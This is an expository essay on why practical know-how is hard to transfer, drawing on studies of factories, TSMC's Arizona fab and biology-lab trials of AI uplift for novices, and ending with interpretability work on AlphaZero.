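Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls information "sticky" when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), he measures stickiness by the extra spending needed to get a piece of information to a particular person in a form that person can use. The same information can therefore be sticky for one recipient and not for another.

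*Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* describes tacit information as a subset of sticky information, which is costly to transfer. Information may also be sticky because there is a lot of it, because its owner charges for it, or because the recipient lacks the background to understand it. Stickiness is easier to measure than tacitness because we can measure it by the cost of transfer, but we can't tell from a high cost which of these problems caused it.

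Von Hippel and his colleague Marcie Tyre studied a case of this kind in a factory that made circuit boards. Engineers had developed a machine that placed components on the boards, using a camera to find metal patterns on the surface. It worked in their laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. The engineers investigated on site and found that it failed on light yellow boards, where the camera could not clearly detect the patterns. Although the two groups were trying to help each other, the factory staff did not know that the boards' varying colour mattered to the engineers, and the engineers had not known to ask about it. Collins's term for this is mismatched salience.

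When information is hard to move, it may be easier to move the work. Von Hippel argues that when one site holds the sticky information needed to solve a problem, people tend to solve it there. When two sites each hold some of it, the work may go back and forth between them, as it did when the engineers had to leave their laboratory to see the machine fail. In a later review, *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* (1998), he reported initial evidence for both patterns. A transfer planned as one handover may therefore need many, and each can add a journey and another trial.

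### What makes a transfer faster

Factories should be able to start using manufacturing knowledge sooner if it is easier to write down or teach. Zander and Kogut (1995) tested this in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, using questionnaires about major Swedish innovations. They asked companies how much of the manufacturing process they could describe in documents, and how easily new workers could learn it from skilled colleagues or from drawings. They compared the answers with how long the companies took to transfer production elsewhere.

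Companies transferred a process significantly faster when they could document it well and teach it easily. This gives some support to economists who think people could codify much tacit knowledge if it were worth their while. But a process may be easy to document because it is simple, in which case a longer manual would not make a difficult process transfer as quickly. Managers rated their own processes, and those who remembered a quick transfer may have been more likely to call the process easy to teach.

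Zander and Kogut found that competitors imitated a product faster when knowledge of the manufacturing process was already common among them, and more slowly when the innovating company kept improving the product or the process. They had expected good documentation to help competitors, because knowledge that a company can easily pass on to its own factories might also be easy to copy, but imitation time did not depend on it.

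When a company transfers a process to another of its own factories, it can supply training and someone to call along with the documents. A competitor may never see the documents and has to rely much more on what it already knows. A company can therefore transfer a process quickly between its factories even when outsiders are slow to imitate it.

### Why good practices stay where they are

Large companies often find that one of their units does a job far better than another. Gabriel Szulanski, who studies business strategy, reported that he often found twofold performance gaps between otherwise comparable units, and had seen gaps as large as tenfold. Managers usually blame attitudes, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of ideas from elsewhere. Szulanski (1996) tested this explanation in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*.

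Szulanski surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente. For each transfer, he sent a questionnaire each to the unit that had the practice, the unit that was to receive it and a third party. He got back 271 questionnaires on 122 transfers of 38 practices, a response rate of 61 per cent. The practices included software development procedures and cost accounting methods. He excluded anything that one person could do alone.

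The respondents rated nine possible barriers and the difficulties they had met at each stage, from deciding on the transfer to making the practice routine. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which weights each barrier and each kind of difficulty so that the two weighted totals correlate as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.87, so the totals shared about 75 per cent (0.87²) of their variance. The weights for the barriers were as follows.

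| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organisation does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| Source does not seem reliable | 0.09 |
| Practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
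| Recipient lacks the ability to make new practices routine | −0.25 |

The most important factor in transferring know-how is absorptive capacity, a term Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. For example, they cited an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned a second programming language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Both groups had the same material to learn, but the Pascal students already understood what a programming language does.

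Cohen and Levinthal concluded that research helps a firm both make its own discoveries and understand other people's. A company that stops doing research in a field to save money, expecting to read about the results later, may no longer be able to use what it reads.

Szulanski's results suggest that willingness to share know-how is not enough to transfer it. The source's lack of motivation, the barrier closest to secrecy, had one of the smallest weights. But people may be reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they didn't want to help a colleague, and a distant relationship between two units may itself result from jealousy. A unit may also have earned a reputation for lacking absorptive capacity because it struggled with the new practice.

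Only 87 of the 271 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis, so the statistics are less secure than they would be with all 271. When Szulanski left out the questions that people had most often skipped, he could use 142, and the same three barriers still ranked highest. He thought the sample might be too small to trust the other weights. He had also asked the companies to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty, and they tended not to report the ones they had abandoned.

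The negative weight seems to mean that transfers were harder for units that were good at making practices routine. Szulanski collected the data four to eight months after the change, and he suggested that at that point this ability partly reflected how firmly the unit held to its old routines. An experienced team may have to unlearn its old way of working before it can adopt a new one.

### Moving the people

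A firm that hires someone who already has a skill doesn't have to work out what to ask. British laboratories learned to build lasers partly by exchanging staff. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer found similar evidence on a larger scale in the early American biotechnology industry, which they studied in *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998).

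Zucker and colleagues identified 327 "star" scientists worldwide who had reported unusually many discoveries of genetic sequences. They then compared where and when the stars were publishing in the United States with where and when firms began to use biotechnology between 1976 and 1989. More firms began to use it in regions where more stars were active, even after the researchers allowed for leading universities and venture capital.

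Anyone could read the stars' discoveries in journals, so a firm could have started almost anywhere if the papers had been enough. Zucker and colleagues argued that the new techniques were at first hard to learn without working beside someone who had mastered them. The few people who had the skill could also profit from it, and many preferred to do so without leaving their universities.

However, a famous scientist brings a firm more than laboratory skill. Investors may trust the firm because of his name, and he may know which research problems are worth pursuing. A scientist who founds a company will also tend to put it near his home, regardless of how much rivals could have learned from his papers. The study shows that the people mattered in addition to the publications, but not how long a capable firm without such a scientist would have needed.

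### Copying a factory without knowing what matters

Intel, the American chip manufacturer, found a way to transfer knowledge even when nobody had identified it. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a small fault in any of them can ruin the product. Manufacturers measure success by yield, the share of chips that work. In the 1980s, Intel's development engineers handed new processes to production factories, which often chose different equipment or made what they thought were improvements. Yields at these factories fell behind, and the engineers had trouble finding out why.

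Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, described how the company transfers a manufacturing process to a new factory in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998). The new factory copies everything at the development site that might affect the process, including equipment, materials, settings and procedures. It may depart from the original only if an exact copy is impossible or a change would bring a very large benefit. Engineers then compare measurements from the two sites at successive stages of production and investigate any that don't match. If somebody later finds an improvement, all the factories adopt it together.

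The usual way to transfer a process is to work out which details matter and explain them. Under Copy Exactly, every detail stays the same unless somebody shows that it is safe to change. An engineer who copies the length of a pipe may preserve something important without learning that it matters, as some builders of the TEA laser did.

Intel reported that new factories reached the yields of the development site much sooner after it adopted the method. This is the company's own account, and over the same years its equipment improved and its engineers gained experience. Even with this method, engineers cannot deliberately copy something they have not noticed, such as an impurity in a local chemical, so they still need the measurements. A rule against local changes may also prevent useful ones.

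Copy Exactly also requires a working factory to copy. It can shorten later transfers, but someone must first make the process work by experiment. A company with only a correct scientific explanation of a new process would have no factory measurements to match its own against.

### TSMC in Arizona

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced in 2020 that it would build a factory, or "fab", in Arizona. The project is a current test of moving know-how between factories. TSMC already made similar chips in Taiwan, owned both factories, and had strong reasons to want the transfer to succeed.

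In 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production from the end of 2024 to the first half of 2025 because of a shortage of skilled workers, according to *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. TSMC said at the time that it could not find enough people with experience of installing equipment in a chip factory, and that it would send technicians from Taiwan to train workers. The shortage was of skills in fitting out the factory, which are different from the skills needed to run the chip-making process.

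The delay was shorter than the company had feared. Mass production began in the last quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). The head of Taiwan's National Development Council said after a visit that the smooth trial run had surprised TSMC. The site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production.

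The yields also suggest that the process moved successfully. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that a TSMC executive had said Arizona's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable factories in Taiwan. By July 2026, TSMC's finance chief said the yield was no worse than at the company's main plant in Taiwan, according to Kommersant's account of a Reuters interview. Both claims come from TSMC, which has investors and governments to reassure, and nobody has published an independent measurement. But very poor yields would have made such a profit difficult.

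TSMC moved many people as well as machines. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. The company had also sent American engineers to Taiwan for training. The good yields therefore show that a company can overcome the barrier if it can send about a thousand experienced people, not that documents and equipment were enough. We don't know how the plant would have performed with far fewer.

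TSMC's Arizona plant started production more than four years after it was announced, but most of that time went on planning, construction and installation, so the delay doesn't show how hard it was to transfer tacit knowledge. Arizona's technological lag behind Taiwan doesn't show this either, because TSMC chooses to start its newest processes in Taiwan and transfer them later.

TSMC now expects its second Arizona fab to begin mass production in the second half of 2027 instead of 2028. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that the chief executive attributed the change to strong demand from American customers. The German technology site Hartware puts more emphasis on learning in *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), reporting that TSMC used to need about six quarters to set up a factory abroad and now needs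 four or five. The first Arizona fab took up to three years to build.

Both explanations may be right, since customers can give a company a reason to build faster and experience can help it do so. But Hartware attributes the improvement to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. TSMC seems to have learned a good deal about building in Arizona, which is useful but provides little evidence of how hard it is to transfer a chip-making process. The second fab's dates are also still plans. In July 2026, Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment would begin to arrive there in the last quarter of the year.

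Most of the obstacles TSMC now mentions have little to do with tacit knowledge. Its finance chief named the supply of construction workers and infrastructure as the limits on expansion, and Focus Taiwan lists water, electricity and complex state regulations. Visas are a more complicated case, since a refused visa is a legal obstacle but delays production only because the company needs that person's experience in Arizona or cannot find enough workers there.

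### Why information leaks faster than ability

Rivals can learn about a company's new technology quickly, even though these transfers are costly. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturing firms how soon their rivals learned about their new technology, and reported the answers in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). The firms said that rivals usually knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, rivals generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year.

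The firms could only estimate what their competitors knew. But they had little reason to exaggerate how badly they kept secrets, and Mansfield could point to many ways for the information to get out. Engineers change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, suppliers serve several customers, and anyone can buy a product and take it apart.

A secret can get out through any one of the people who know it. Suppose 50 employees know how a process works and each has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A rival needs to hear the secret only once and can then copy it for all its staff.

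Skill doesn't spread this way, because everyone who needs it has to practise. Gorman (2002), in *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer*, distinguishes information from skills, judgment and wisdom, and Mansfield measured mostly information. A rival may find out within a year which catalyst a chemical company uses but still have to learn how to keep it working in its own plant.

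An earlier study by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took about 70 per cent as long. An imitator would typically have needed about two years to copy a product that took three years to develop, even though the innovator had already shown that it worked.

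Imitators spent only part of those two years acquiring tacit knowledge. They also had to build factories, find ways around patents and, for drugs, get official approval. The savings also varied, and in about one in seven cases imitation cost at least as much as the original development. Mansfield and colleagues attributed this partly to the innovator's technical know-how, which was sometimes so hard to acquire that the imitator had to develop its own.

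## Whether AI can supply practical know-how in the laboratory

An imitator that cannot hire the innovator's staff can now look for the know-how in a language model. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, learn from a very large amount of text and can answer questions about it. Much of what the laser builders lacked was easy to explain once somebody knew to ask, so a model that could answer their questions might have saved them months of visits and telephone calls. Such a model might have helped much less with a manual skill such as greasing a thread.

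Researchers have tested this mostly in biology, where they worry about what newcomers might learn to do.

### Why biosecurity researchers began to measure it

Many biosecurity specialists regarded a lack of laboratory skill as one of the main barriers to the misuse of dangerous biological agents, since much of the explicit knowledge is public. For a time, AI companies could rule out much of the danger with written tests, because a model that answered biology questions worse than experts did was unlikely to turn a novice into an expert.

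The argument that AI cannot supply practical laboratory know-how no longer held by early 2025. Luca Righetti, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, by the end of that year, every leading model the institute tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments on paper. It also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a virology task, compared with those who had only the internet.

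But the person who writes a troubleshooting question has already picked out the details that matter and described them in the right terms. A novice at the bench may not notice that the liquid has gone cloudy, or may not think it worth mentioning. The same problem, mismatched salience, held up the Glasgow physicists. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that working out why a delicate experiment has failed is a skill nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

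Researchers therefore began to measure uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. In most early studies, participants wrote plans. The few studies conducted in a laboratory were short or had ten participants or fewer.

### Novices on written tasks

Models help novices a great deal with tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants could use either several leading models or only the internet. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, switching between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each.

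Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them, so novices with models were right roughly three and a half times as often.

On one set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 28 per cent with AI models and 5 per cent without, while experts without models scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the novices using models may have outscored them partly because they had more time.

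Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A person could succeed on these tasks by copying the right answer, but can't keep cells alive that way.

In one exercise, all the participants received the published paper describing the method they needed. Novices without models scored 58 per cent and those with models 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models gave no advantage because nobody had to search for the right source. An omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable, but it suggests that part of the gain elsewhere came from finding explicit knowledge faster.

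The researchers suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results provide little evidence about manual tacit knowledge, because nobody carried out a laboratory experiment. They call the models' effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

### A trial at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI can supply practical know-how in the laboratory. The participants were 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use large language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day.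 The first group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

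Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The researchers also blocked email and messaging, so participants could not ask another person for help. None of the laser builders Collins interviewed had succeeded without personal contact. The trial tests how far capable strangers get without it, and whether a model helps them get further.

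Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, gives the following rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | With models (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82 | 78 |
| Growing cells | 69 | 55 |
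| Molecular cloning | 16 | 18 |
| Producing a virus | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with AI models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, against 62.5 per cent of the others. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

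The internet group's success at growing cells may be more informative. People usually learn from an experienced colleague how to keep a culture sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, so Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find the task hard. Yet more than half of the internet group, who had neither a teacher nor an AI model, learned enough from public sources and their own mistakes to grow cells within eight weeks.

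Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Like the old videos that helped one of the Dutch psychologists, those on YouTube seem to have conveyed some ostensive knowledge.

### What nine completions can rule out

The group with models completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as the group with the internet alone, but there were only nine completions, so the true ratio could be very different. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices can finish with the internet alone, this range means that between about 1.6 and 17 per cent could finish with models.

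The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models had enabled a third of novices to finish in eight weeks, about 26 of the 77 would have done so instead of four. But the result is compatible with models either doubling or halving the completion rate. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, and people would have described the result as a slight benefit.

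Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be an important effect, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

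The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI access helped at all at about 86 per cent. However, they chose this method after seeing how few people finished, so the result is better used as a starting point for the next trial than as a finding.

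The figure of 1.42 applies to one task, and we can't just multiply it across the tasks in a longer project. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely. But the researchers estimated a figure of only 1.32 for the core sequence.

Participants who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. They could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells successfully, so the finishers were those who managed both the cloning and the virus. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, the table's rates would imply about four finishers across the two groups, but there were nine. Some participants had dropped out, which explains a little of this, but novices also seem to have differed a good deal in how well they learned without a teacher.

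People with models got further on average. A larger share of them than of those without succeeded at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. These results overlap as evidence, since anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern fits a tool that shortens learning without removing the need for it. More people with models might have finished in twelve weeks, but the trial stopped at eight.

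### Wrong advice and missing skill

A failed experiment does not show whether the novice planned it badly or carried it out badly. In molecular cloning, the one task in which the group with models did worse, participants had to plan which pieces of DNA would fit together by comparing their sequences, and then join them by hand in the laboratory.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made lack of manual skill look like the main problem.

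Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different account, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had asked for the right pieces along with several wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 used a wrong combination, and four more had the right pieces but joined them by the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, so the 12 successes amount to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan instead of 21 per cent.

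Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, and the answer can be written down in full. The models therefore gave bad advice on explicit knowledge, where a text-based assistant should be most useful. Novices would have had trouble spotting the errors. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

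But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so the manual work was hard too. The 41 per cent success rate in this group may understate that difficulty, because people who planned well were perhaps also more careful in the laboratory. Only 18 per cent of the internet group succeeded, even without using the models. Bad advice is a better explanation of why the models did not help than of why most novices failed.

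Using a model more did not predict success at growing cells, and 40 per cent of people with models never uploaded a photograph. Over the weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices using an AI model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The institute's report includes no figures for these studies. The novices who consulted the model more may also have been more persistent in general, which could explain some of their success.

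### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study shows in more detail what happens when a novice asks a model about a particular machine. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants were asked to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a human protein, which takes about three days. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used only the internet.

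Three of the five participants with ChatGPT completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of those without it. After a second attempt, four ChatGPT users and three of the others had completed it, and tests confirmed the protein in samples from three ChatGPT users and two of the others. These numbers are too small to show an effect. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its users would have had a first-attempt lead at least this large by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap.

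The researchers also watched volunteers work with ChatGPT. They first tried a version that could see and speak, but volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also kept mentioning a red button on equipment that had none. A later version, which could search at length before answering, seemed to fix this error, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

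The red button is a small example of local knowledge. A manual that is correct for a typical machine may be wrong about the one on the bench. The volunteers had not used that machine, but anyone who had could have corrected the mistake immediately.

### Can a model advise on each part?

Researchers disagree about what such results imply. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments had relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In their view, a difficult technical project breaks down into elements, such as obtaining materials and carrying out each procedure, that people can describe in words, so a model can advise on each one. They also pointed to people without formal training who had taught themselves demanding technical work.

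Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, rejects this kind of argument in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side. But she thinks analysts have defined all tacit knowledge as laboratory tips, leaving out habits people do not know they have, knowledge a team holds collectively, and an organisation's ways of working.

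She also argues that no procedure works everywhere without changes. A Soviet institute once designed a biological weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to make the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when some of the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three years of experiments to adapt the process to their own equipment, skills and surroundings, and the product still differed from the original.

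The trials support Brent and McKelvey on basic technique. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that people can pass on unconscious personal skills only through long work side by side. But more than half of the novices in the internet group acquired whatever skills they needed to grow cells, and they did so without meeting anyone who had them. They may have worked out some of these skills themselves, but they did so within eight weeks.

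The cloning results support a different part of her case, that people without some knowledge of a field cannot tell good advice from bad. Breaking a project into parts doesn't help if the advice on one part is wrong and the user cannot tell. This objection is more about how often models are wrong than about tacit knowledge, so it should weaken as models improve.

We can learn little from either trial about adaptation to local conditions. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, and the list of materials included everything they needed. Fitting published methods to unfamiliar machines required modest adaptation, but participants did not have to set up a laboratory or work with poor water or the wrong supplies. They also worked alone on separate tasks, so the trial could not reveal a shortage of the knowledge that teams share.

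Adapting a process to a new site would probably remain slow even with a much better AI adviser, because it may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. If a process fails because the local water is slightly different, its designers would not have known to mention this in the instructions, so somebody has to discover it at the site. Researchers can use a model to choose what to measure first, which may save many failed attempts, but they need experiments to find out which of its suggestions is right.

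### Newer models and experienced scientists

The models in these trials are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the cloning participants, and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This is likely for the planning steps, but they compared only the models' advice and did not test how well new novices did when following it.

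OpenAI has begun to test models on something closer to laboratory judgment. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw data from routine experiments. According to the paper, everyday results include failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which the tidy figures in scientific papers tend to leave out. This test too measures what a model can do with evidence it is given, and a novice would still have to collect that evidence properly.

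No published trial appears to have tested people using 2026 models in a laboratory, or to have compared experienced scientists at the bench with and without a model. The lack of evidence on experienced scientists may be the more serious gap, because they can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills, so a model's good ideas might help them much more than they would help a novice. Anthropic has reported that biologists with doctorates did better on written tasks when they had its models, but nobody then had to make the written plans work in a laboratory.

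Righetti, also one of the trial's authors, explained for METR why such studies are rare. The trial of novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. He proposed repeating it about twice a year. He thought trials with experts would be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

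### Experiments that a model designs and robots carry out

Another approach leaves out the novice. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, one-armed robots measure and mix liquids inside glass cases, and a track carries samples between them. Scientists there already used AI to turn their designs into instructions for the robots. In a project with OpenAI, they let the model GPT-5 design the experiments as well.

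Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions to find a cheaper way of making a standard fluorescent protein with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The work took six months and six rounds, with GPT-5 using the results of each round to plan the next. The cost fell to $422 a gram, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698. The two companies behind the work published the result themselves, and independent scientists had not yet reviewed the paper when Yellowstone Public Radio covered it in June in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

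The robots removed the need for a steady and patient hand. About a fifth of the novices in the Cambridge trial did not learn to measure small volumes accurately enough within eight weeks, whereas Ginkgo's machines averaged about 200 reactions a day for six months. As with the PCR machine, engineers had standardised the task. GPT-5 also decided which mixtures to try next and wrote entries in the laboratory notebook, work that scientists usually do.

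Ginkgo's staff still made many of the judgments. Reshma Shetty, a Ginkgo co-founder, told Buntz that people had chosen the problem, the measure of success and the limits within which GPT-5 could design. They also prepared the ingredients. The largest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, tools for analysing data and a paper by the team whose record it was meant to beat. But in the same round Ginkgo's scientists switched to better DNA and a better cell extract, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to the model.

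Automation also creates practical work. Someone has to load, calibrate and repair the machines, and recognise when a blocked tube, not the chemistry, has caused an odd result. A chemist who only wants the protein may not need these skills, but someone in the laboratory does. Ginkgo has been building its laboratory for nearly two decades, starting with equipment its founders bought on eBay, so a newcomer with the same AI model would still lack that laboratory.

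People can also do the laboratory work for an AI. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had proposed changes that made a standard cloning procedure much more efficient, and that scientists had carried out the experiments. The scientists already knew how to clone DNA, so they could try each suggestion without the training that the novices in Cambridge would have needed.

Even with skilled people or robots to do the lab work, GPT-5 needed more than its existing knowledge to produce the cheapest recipe. It relied on thousands of results from mixtures that mostly turned out worse. The robots made trial and error much faster and cheaper, but it still took six months to lower the protein's cost. Shetty doubted that biology would ever be able to do without laboratory experiments, though she said that other scientists dispute this.

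## What people have learned by studying AI models

When GPT-5 proposed a new mixture, Ginkgo's robots could make it from the written instructions. Finding out what a model has learned by looking inside it is much harder. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have to work out what those numbers represent before anyone can use them.

Researchers have worked out completely how neural networks do some very simple tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2. The network in effect places numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. On a clock with p hours, the number n sits at an angle of 360kn/p degrees, where k is a whole number. If p is 12 and k is 1, then 9 is at 270 degrees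 and 5 is at 150. These add up to 420 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, the position of 2.

Anyone who knows a little trigonometry can follow and check this method. But people could already add on a clock, so reading the method out of the network did not enable them to do anything new.

### Finding new ideas in a chess program

AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good place to look for new knowledge. It plays better than any human, and it learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could still predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Since AlphaZero rediscovered these concepts on its own, it may also have found some that people don't know.

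In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people had not, and to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is somewhat more cautious.

AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and chooses the most promising one. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero chooses one continuation over another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a set of weights on the network's activations. They looked for the simplest weights that scored the chosen continuation higher than the rejected ones.

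In symbols, they looked for the vector of weights v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen continuation and z⁻ₜ for those in a rejected one. Suppose there were only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) in the rejected line. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 1, so they would pass. A real layer of the network had 16,384 activations. (Weights of zero would also satisfy the inequality as printed, so the working version presumably required a minimum margin.)

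The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequality held in 99 per cent of new cases for simple concepts, such as which pieces were on the board, and in 76 per cent for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

Researchers searched for unknown concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They found many candidates, but most were of no use to other players, and some applied to only one position.

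### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to another program, a test that removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. The student soon reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less.

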